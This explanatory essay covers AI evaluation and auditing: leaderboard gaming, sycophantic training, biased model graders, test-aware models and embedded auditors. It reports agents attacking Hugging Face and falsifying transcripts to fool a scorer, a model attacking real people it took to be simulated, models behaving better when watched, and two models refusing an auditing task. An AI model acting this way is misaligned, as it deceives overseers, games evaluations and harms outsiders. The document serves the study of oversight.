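Every score contains some luck because it comes from a limited sample of votes. Suppose a developer enters 27 equally good versions of a model, and the luck in each score independently follows the same bell curve. The highest score will be, on average, about two standard deviations above the middle of the curve. Publishing only that version raises the developer's score by that amount, although the version is no better than the other 26.

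For a model that faces evenly matched opponents of known strength, s is roughly 347/√v points, where v is the number of votes. The table uses this approximation, which ignores ties, to convert the gain into points.

| Equally good versions tested | Gain in standard deviations | Points gained, 1,000 votes each | Points gained, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
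| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

A 22-point lead means winning 53 percent of votes instead of 50. No user would notice the difference, but it can move a model up several places in a crowded ranking. When Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, one copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them.

LMArena, the organisation that ran the site, replied that the two results were within each other's margins of error, so the system had worked as it should. That is correct, but a developer who has both scores can publish the 1069. LMArena's stronger objection, in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, was about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated the gain from private testing, and their paper gives it as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in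 another. LMArena pointed out that these figures depend on how widely the simulated scores vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

These figures don't show how much Meta gained. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private versions' scores, and the versions probably differed in quality. If quality and luck each varied with a standard deviation of 11 points, the best of 27 versions would score about 31 points above the average, and half of that lead would reflect better quality. LMArena's argument that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model applies to that half.

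Both sides had an interest in the dispute. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard. LMArena needed developers to keep supplying new models. It denied favouring anyone. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine.

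### What fresh votes can't correct

LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, the site would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. New votes help because a version that scored well by luck in private testing can't be expected to be lucky again. But if the site still counts the old votes, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones leaves about three-fifths of the original bias.

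The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, are broader and now give every model tested anonymously before release a preliminary score until it has "enough fresh votes". Developers can still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't like. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every private result permanently and to cap the number of versions, perhaps at three. The rules include neither measure.

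Meta's Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, reached second place on Arena's leaderboard in April 2025, and users who tried it wondered why. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a news report from that spring, the version on the leaderboard may have been a slightly different model that Meta had "optimized for conversationality". A developer that wants a score for a model in early release must now confirm in writing that it is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if the two differ.

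More votes also can't correct for developers training their models to suit the voters. Private testing helps developers do this, because they receive the questions that visitors ask their models. When Singh and colleagues went from one private version to three, the share of questions they collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. They then trained otherwise similar models with and without data from the site. On ArenaHard, a test made from the same sort of questions, the win rate rose from 23.5 percent without Arena data to 49.9 percent when it made up 70 percent of the training mixture. The gains on other tasks were small.

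LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by an AI model, so the experiment did not directly measure human votes. It is therefore unknown how many Arena points a developer could gain this way. The experiment still shows that a model can improve a great deal on one kind of test while hardly improving elsewhere.

### The update that flattered its users

Training a model partly on users' approval can make it sycophantic, as OpenAI found in April 2025. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

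OpenAI trains such updates by first showing the model examples of good answers and then rewarding answers that score well on several signals. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thought the combined changes had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new signal was useful because a thumbs-down often identifies a real fault. But people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the model learned to produce more of those.

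The checks before release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery and released the update anyway. The company later admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI.

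Most of the raters probably gave their honest opinion of the answer in front of them, and nobody had bribed or deceived them. The score measured whether people liked an answer when they read it, but OpenAI wanted to know whether the answer had helped them. Telling the two apart would have required a later measure, such as whether users still thought the advice was good a month afterwards. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and promised to change its training methods and add more ways for users to give feedback. More feedback of the same kind would not help, because it would have the same bias.

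### Handing the grading to models

Human grading is also slow. At Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes per model, testing 27 versions takes 27,000 votes, and a training run can produce far more answers than people could read. A model grader can score them as fast as the developer's computing budget allows. It can also read the record of an AI agent's full day of programming, which few human raters would finish.

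A model grader receives the question, one or two answers and usually a written standard, and it returns a score or picks a winner. Nobody can influence it with a job offer or repeated complaints. However, its operator chooses the grading model, writes the standard and can change either, and the operator is often the company whose model it grades.

Model graders do about as well as people at some tasks. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had people and GPT-4 compare answers to 80 conversational questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 85 percent of the time, while the human raters agreed with each other 81 percent. Later model graders can reproduce entire rankings. Singh and colleagues report a correlation of 98.6 percent between ArenaHard's and Chatbot Arena's results.

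That correlation was measured on models that mostly had not been trained for ArenaHard. It may not hold once developers start training for it, and the experiment with Arena data suggests how quickly it might weaken. Both figures also measure agreement with human taste, so a grader that shared people's liking for flattery would score well on both. Model graders also give high marks to some answers without merit.

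### Graders that prefer their own answers

A model that grades its own answers against a competitor's may favour its own. Researchers can measure this by having people judge the same answers. If a model's answers win 50 percent of the time with human raters but 60 percent when the model is the grader, its self-preference is 10 percentage points.

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 favoured itself by about 10 percentage points in win rate, and Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, by about 25. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and the other two also favoured some competitors, so with limited data the researchers did not consider the bias established. Those models are long obsolete, and their figures should not be applied to current graders. Still, a 10-point shift in the win rate between two equally good models is worth about 70 points on Arena's scale, three times the expected gain from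 publishing the best of 27 versions with 1,000 votes each.

A model can favor its own answers without anything like loyalty. If it has learned a false statement, it may include that statement in an answer and then, as the grader, mark the answer correct. It may also rate its own style as clearer. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models could distinguish their own summaries from those written by people and other models better than chance. When the researchers trained models to do this better, the models' self-preference grew roughly in proportion. Hiding the author's name, which works reasonably well for human judges, is therefore not enough for model graders.

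The advantage can also pass to other models. Developers often train a new model on answers written by an existing one, because this is cheaper than paying people to write them, and the new model picks up some of the older one's habits. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Preference Leakage* that graders favoured models trained on answers from the grader itself or from a related model. A developer could exploit this without access to the grader, by guessing which model a test will use and training on that model's output. Many would benefit by accident, since models that write good training data also tend to make good graders.

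Using a grader from another company removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but another can remain because the model under test may have learned from that company's output too.

### Why a hundred copies are not a panel

A developer can also run many graders and average their scores. Averaging works well if the graders make different mistakes. Suppose each grader's error has variance s², and the errors of any two graders have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average of m graders combines m individual variances with m(m − 1) shared terms:

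(1/m²) × [m × s² + m(m − 1) × r × s²] = s²(r + (1 − r)/m)

As m grows, the part that belongs to individual graders shrinks towards zero, but the shared part, s² × r, stays the same. The table shows the effect for two illustrative values of r.

| | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance with one grader | s² | s² |
| Variance with 100 graders | 0.208 s² | 0.604 s² |
| Unrelated graders that would do as well | 4.8 | 1.7 |
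| Best possible, with unlimited graders | 5 | 1.7 |

When r is 0.6, the average of a hundred graders is less accurate than the average of two unrelated ones. Three graders with r at 0.2 would also be more accurate than the hundred, because their average has a variance of 0.467 s².

Copies of the same model can disagree because a model's output is partly random, but they share their training and hence most of their blind spots. Switching to different models helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models tended to have more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

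The formula also assumes that errors are random. If training has led the model to produce a kind of answer that one copy of the grader overrates, all the other copies will probably overrate it too, and their agreement will make the score look reliable. Comparing the graders can't reveal such an error, so a developer would have to check a random sample of answers in some other way, for instance with human experts who haven't seen the scores.

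### Judging research proposals

Experts are a worse standard when they disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell good proposals for AI safety research from weaker ones. This matters to developers who want AI to take over some of that research, since choosing a poor project can waste months.

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote the proposals. For each research question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals individually, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. After the discussion, they agreed 68 percent of the time on preferences they held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that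 another researcher would agree with the label on 77 percent of the 92 remaining pairs.

Almost all the models that Baig and colleagues tested scored within two standard deviations of chance. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the label on 60 percent of the pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so even this result is hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50 percent, although both were among the best at carrying out long tasks.

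Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it was right on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models do worse when both proposals answer the same question because they give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. A grader with a consistent bias like this can do worse than chance, and averaging more copies of it would only make the wrong verdict more consistent.

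The comparison with people has limits too. The 77 percent applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because researchers had clear preferences, and people would agree less on ordinary pairs. The labels also record experts' preferences, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which work. Self-preference can't explain the result, though, because the same model wrote both proposals in every pair.

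Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that much of the bad behaviour in current models comes from poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training, which rewards models for appearing to succeed. That is one researcher's judgement, but it fits the GPT-4o case, where training rewarded the appearance of being helpful.

### Models that suspect a test

Even a perfect grader can only score the behaviour it sees. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise emissions tests, but AI models have learned to recognise tests without anyone programming them to. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published results for a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases the model considered that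 it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it follows its intended goals.

Models from more than one company show this awareness. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost none to nearly the American level within a few months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on models that reason about how they will be graded or rewarded. In July 2026, some of the company's agents retrieved private grading code.

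A model can consider that a situation might be a test without behaving differently because of it. Suppose a model completes 1,000 test cases without misbehaving, and considers that it might be in a test in all but 40 of them. If its behaviour doesn't depend on suspicion, a failure rate above about 0.3 percent is unlikely. If it does, only those 40 cases are evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and they can't rule out a failure rate as high as 7 percent. The 40 cases may also be unrepresentative, since they are probably the simplest ones and a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

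The other missing number is how often the model suspects it is being tested in ordinary use. If that rate were also 96 percent, the test would be a good guide to how the model behaves there.

Experiments on how suspicion affects behaviour have given mixed results. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The agents were working on long tasks and ran into a warning, restriction or other obstacle. All six made the right decision less often in the tests than in real use, the opposite of what Volkswagen's cars did. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for raised its success rate substantially, and giving it a false purpose lowered the rate. The models that most often guessed the purpose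 wrongly had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

A small experiment on newer models found the more worrying pattern, in which a model broke a rule less often when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a programming task with a forbidden shortcut, with and without an added line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of attempts without the line and 7 percent with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell from 57 percent to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and used only one task and one added line, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

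In the same experiments, a model grader marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. peralice skimmed the solutions and thought the grader had a bug, because Fable's explanations sounded honest. A closer reading showed that the grader was right, since the numbers in the explanations differed from those in the code. A human reviewer who relies on the model's account can be easier to mislead than a grader that reads everything.

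Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behavior, as well as how often that suspicion occurs. In its tests of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript, and a model grader then scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts reached that level, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell whether to adjust the safety scores up or down. The 43 percent figure also depends on a model grader, which could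 misjudge when a choice was influenced.

Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also lead a model to behave worse. During a cybersecurity test at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was real.

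A failure on a test counts against a model whatever it believed at the time, but a clean record is weaker evidence in its favor the more often it suspected a test. Six days after publishing its GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI added a similar warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

Developers can make tests more realistic or compare them with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use directly, and *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of models in use and simulations of deployment alongside its fixed tests. Evaluators can also read a model's reasoning for signs of suspicion, but this may not work for long. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let evaluators and monitors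 catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Real use is less likely to look like a test to a model, but the records belong to the developer, and an outside evaluator can examine them only if the developer allows it.

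## Outside audits of AI companies, by people and by AI agents

Outside auditors need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model or a model in real use. Few laws require developers to give it, so most outside audits of the leading AI companies depend on agreements the companies negotiate with auditors they have chosen. European carmakers also chose the technical services that tested their cars, and those services relied on the carmakers' fees. Several of the best-known AI auditors refuse payment from the companies but still depend on them for access, records, computing, and sometimes the AI models that help with the audit.

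### Who the auditors are and who pays

In a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an organisation concerned with AI risk, OpenAI said it had given outside testers early and near-final versions of its o3 model. The testers it named were the American and British government AI safety institutes and three private organisations, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs.

In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. The companies decided what non-public information METR could disclose.

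Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations in October 2026. The update says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. An auditor who depends on the inspected firm's fees has a reason to please it, as an experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat confirmed.

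METR's policy is to take no payment for assessments like the one it carried out at OpenAI in August 2026, though it accepts free use of a company's models. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, describes a similar arrangement in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It takes no fee, but OpenAI pays for the computing and provides devices and a place to work. Refusing a fee removes one reason to be lenient, but an auditor that can't work without the company's free computing still has another, because it could lose that computing.

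### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down and proposed that outside evaluators work inside them to verify that they did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon pledged that OpenAI would also take in outside evaluators. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The six-person team works in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions but can require it to redact some sensitive information.

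A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares two of these agreements with Anthropic's arrangement.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and many past records |
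| Redactions | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI can request them for confidential information | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
| Other publishing terms | No company veto | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what employees tell it | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's agreement with OpenAI covers the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR sets its own priorities within that run and looks for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks more like contract work than an audit.

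OpenAI's terms are narrower than the "employee level" access Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the pilot with that offer, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable to it. Mowshowitz still welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027, but the details are not yet settled.

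The ban on publishing results about internal models could matter a great deal. About 95 percent of the OpenAI agents that attacked another company in July 2026 ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Under Transluce's terms, an auditor who had found the same behaviour in that model could not have told the public, but could have told the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive Transluce's complete findings.

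The restriction on what Apollo may report from employees could also hide important evidence. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. If an engineer tells Apollo about a problem that left no record, OpenAI can refuse to confirm it. Apollo may then report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it may not report what the engineer said.

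OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is reasonable when publication would help an attacker. But it also lets a company fix only the examples an auditor found and not their cause, unless the auditor can test again with new examples.

### How an auditor could become captive

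Auditors who work in a company's offices may come to like the people there. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, join the staff for drinks on Fridays and then find it hard to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Tirole recommended short relationships for this reason, but an auditor who leaves after six weeks may not learn enough to find serious problems.

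Some auditors knew AI company staff before they began working inside the companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to step aside. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has there.

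The prospect of a job or an acquisition could also influence assessors. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but other assessors may hope for such an offer. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which address part of this problem. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who take part. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but a company could use the same power to exclude someone it considers difficult.

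Auditors' dependence on future access may be the hardest pressure to remove. To its credit, METR disclosed in a footnote to its August report on OpenAI that it had been aware its work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. It said this awareness had affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its substantive conclusions. The pressure did not require anyone to offer METR anything.

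### What METR published against its hosts

METR has criticised companies that give it access. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on the automation of AI research, and said the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR published both this review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

On 20 October 2026, METR published another critical review, covering the section of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods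 would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A thoroughly captured auditor would be unlikely to write this. But METR still agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, and its review came out only five days after Anthropic announced the new access, so the review is weak evidence about how METR will judge Anthropic after a year in its offices. Apollo's record is similar. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its earlier joint work with OpenAI showed that, as training progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader wants over what users ask for. OpenAI allowed this unflattering result to be published, although outsiders can't know whether others were left out.

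Redactions make outside audits harder to judge. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers advance faster. METR was free to disclose this, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

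Readers can see from this openness about redactions how much they must take on trust, but they can't check whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly. A second team with the same access and no social ties to Anthropic could independently measure METR's leniency, but no one appears to have published such a comparison.

### What the law requires

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed in 2026, includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Binding requirements are less specific. The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do. It also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, and lets the European Commission evaluate such models itself. None of these provisions gives a private auditor like METR the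 right to enter a company.

CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. Requiring audits would not make the auditors independent. If developers could choose among competing auditors, the auditors could attract customers by being lenient, as garages do with emissions tests.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) surveys the existing standards and proposals. AEF-1, a voluntary checklist that Transluce will use to report its working conditions, sets a baseline for independence, access and transparency. It doesn't require access to a company's code, development process or people. Brundage and colleagues have proposed four levels of assurance. From the second level up, auditors would have months of deep access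 and the authority to interview staff. Hadfield and Clark want governments to license private firms to verify that developers obey the rules.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI now writes at least 75 percent of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose that an independent auditor pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to stop developing it until they could. Staff could rehearse for the interview, but they wouldn't know which piece the auditor would pick. The answers would also give auditors evidence that doesn't come from a log or from a model's summary of one.

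### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

The most detailed public example of an AI-assisted audit followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, which tests whether AI agents can exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

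The agents' instructions told them to use one particular flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. But the test designers themselves estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited that way. The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. However, they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked in order to fool it. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer, more than to steal the answers.

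As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never built the check the agents expected, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. Because they believed the check existed, they avoided the easy form of cheating and turned to a much more damaging one. This is displacement, even though the check existed only in their reasoning.

OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee working for METR. They spent six days at the company over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

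OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, which ended on 13 July and excluded a later episode in which agents broke into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI also supplied all the records. For the first two visits, it provided about 285 transcripts selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196.

To check this broader set, METR drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. It estimated that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the message board. That is good evidence that OpenAI hadn't left out many of the agents involved, though the company supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

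The agents also threatened the evidence. Many looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them. METR estimated that about 7 percent of the transcripts contained small falsified passages, all of them obvious experiments. It found no sign of larger changes but couldn't rule them out.

OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published report. It limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than 100. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

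### OpenAI's model reads the records

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). If the average were 5 million tokens, or about 3.75 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 250 hours to read one transcript and more than 160 working years to read all 1,300. METR therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, which searched for patterns and picked out passages for the investigators to examine.

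These analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that powered about 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack. METR also needed OpenAI to turn off filters that interfered with the model's work on cybersecurity material, and called this change crucial.

The analysis used roughly $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. OpenAI initially let METR process 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR had to ask repeatedly for these increases. With the invented average of 5 million tokens, one complete reading would take about 2 hours 40 minutes at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last. Over a few days on site, that difference determines how many questions an auditor can check against the whole set of records. METR praised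 OpenAI for the unusually high limits, but OpenAI could have refused to provide them.

METR reported that the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but said the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

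The errors may also have tended to favor the agents being analyzed. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious act as something harmless, and the analysis agent's account didn't make the deception clear. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the episode, it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the concern. Another copy of the same model is a poor check on the first because the two are likely to share a bias.

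METR had no specific evidence that its analysis agents lied, but it couldn't rule this out and wasn't confident it would have noticed. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the account of the agents' motives. The investigators could check the counts against the raw data, while the account of motives depends more on which passages the model selected and how it summarised them.

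### Tests of AI auditors

Hall and Thompson tested how reliable such agents are. They asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to search transcripts for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better score, and sandbagging, in which it hides what it can do. METR had collected the transcripts earlier, and people had already checked them for both. The best of the models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80 percent of the sandbagging when wrongly flagging 5 percent of the transcripts with no misbehaviour.

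Those rates are less useful when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 1 percent of 100,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. The auditor would flag 800 of those 1,000 transcripts and miss 200, but would also flag 4,950 transcripts without sandbagging, so only about one flag in seven would be correct. Someone would then have to examine 5,750 transcripts, many of them longer than a person could read in a week.

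Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors aren't suited to catching nearly every case but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The estimate comes from

π = (f − a)/(h − a)

where π is the true share of bad transcripts, f is the share the auditor flags, h is the share of bad transcripts it catches, and a is the share of innocent ones it flags by mistake. In the example, f is 5.75 percent, which gives the correct answer of 1 percent.

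However, the result depends heavily on a, the share of innocent transcripts that the auditor wrongly flags. If a rose to 5.5 percent in a new setting and everyone still assumed 5 percent, the estimate would rise from 1 percent to about 1.7 percent. If a fifth of the transcripts were bad, the same mistake would raise the estimate only from 20 percent to 20.5 percent. AI auditors can therefore measure common misbehaviour well but rare misbehaviour less reliably, and the most dangerous kinds may be rare.

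The test may also have been easier than real audits. Researchers typically produced the sandbagging cases by telling a model to sabotage its task and then deleting the instruction from its recorded reasoning. A model with its own reasons to hide an ability might do so more subtly. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether a model is lenient towards other models from the same company, which would be the most relevant result for METR's investigation. They also tried two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused the task. Hall and Thompson think different instructions might have worked.

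People can also conduct audits with AI assistance. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people try to make a shopping assistant give harmful or otherwise faulty answers, both with and without AI help. One AI agent suggested things to try, another flagged possible failures and a third drafted the report. With this help, the share of successful attempts rose from 4.0 to 14.2 percent, and individual auditors tried a wider range of approaches.

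The help also made the auditors less independent. The AI's suggestions gave them new ideas but sometimes narrowed what they tried next, and they often accepted its assessments and draft reports with few changes. A person who signs a report that a model wrote adds less of a check than readers might expect. Park and colleagues also interviewed four people who work on responsible AI in industry. These interviewees wanted to know what an audit had covered and whether they could reproduce its findings, and they thought the auditing agents themselves needed evaluation.

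*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, November 2026) compared AI auditors with human auditors who had AI help. The AI auditors' combined findings covered about as much as the human auditors' did, and both groups missed more than half of the problems.

### What an AI audit needs from the audited company

A company often controls something that an AI agent's audit depends on, so it may be able to influence the audit without directly changing the auditor's conclusions. The table lists six such dependencies and whether a human auditor has the same weakness.

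| What the audit needs | How an AI auditor may depend on the company | Does a human auditor? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The company may have trained it, and can change or withdraw it | No, though the company may approve or later hire the person |
| Computing | The company may pay for it and limit its speed | Only slightly |
| Logs | The company holds them and selects what to share | Yes, but a person can also question staff |
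| Instructions | The company may write them if it runs the audit | Partly, because it can restrict the scope |
| Thresholds | The company may choose the score at which the auditor reports a problem | Partly, because it may define what counts as serious |
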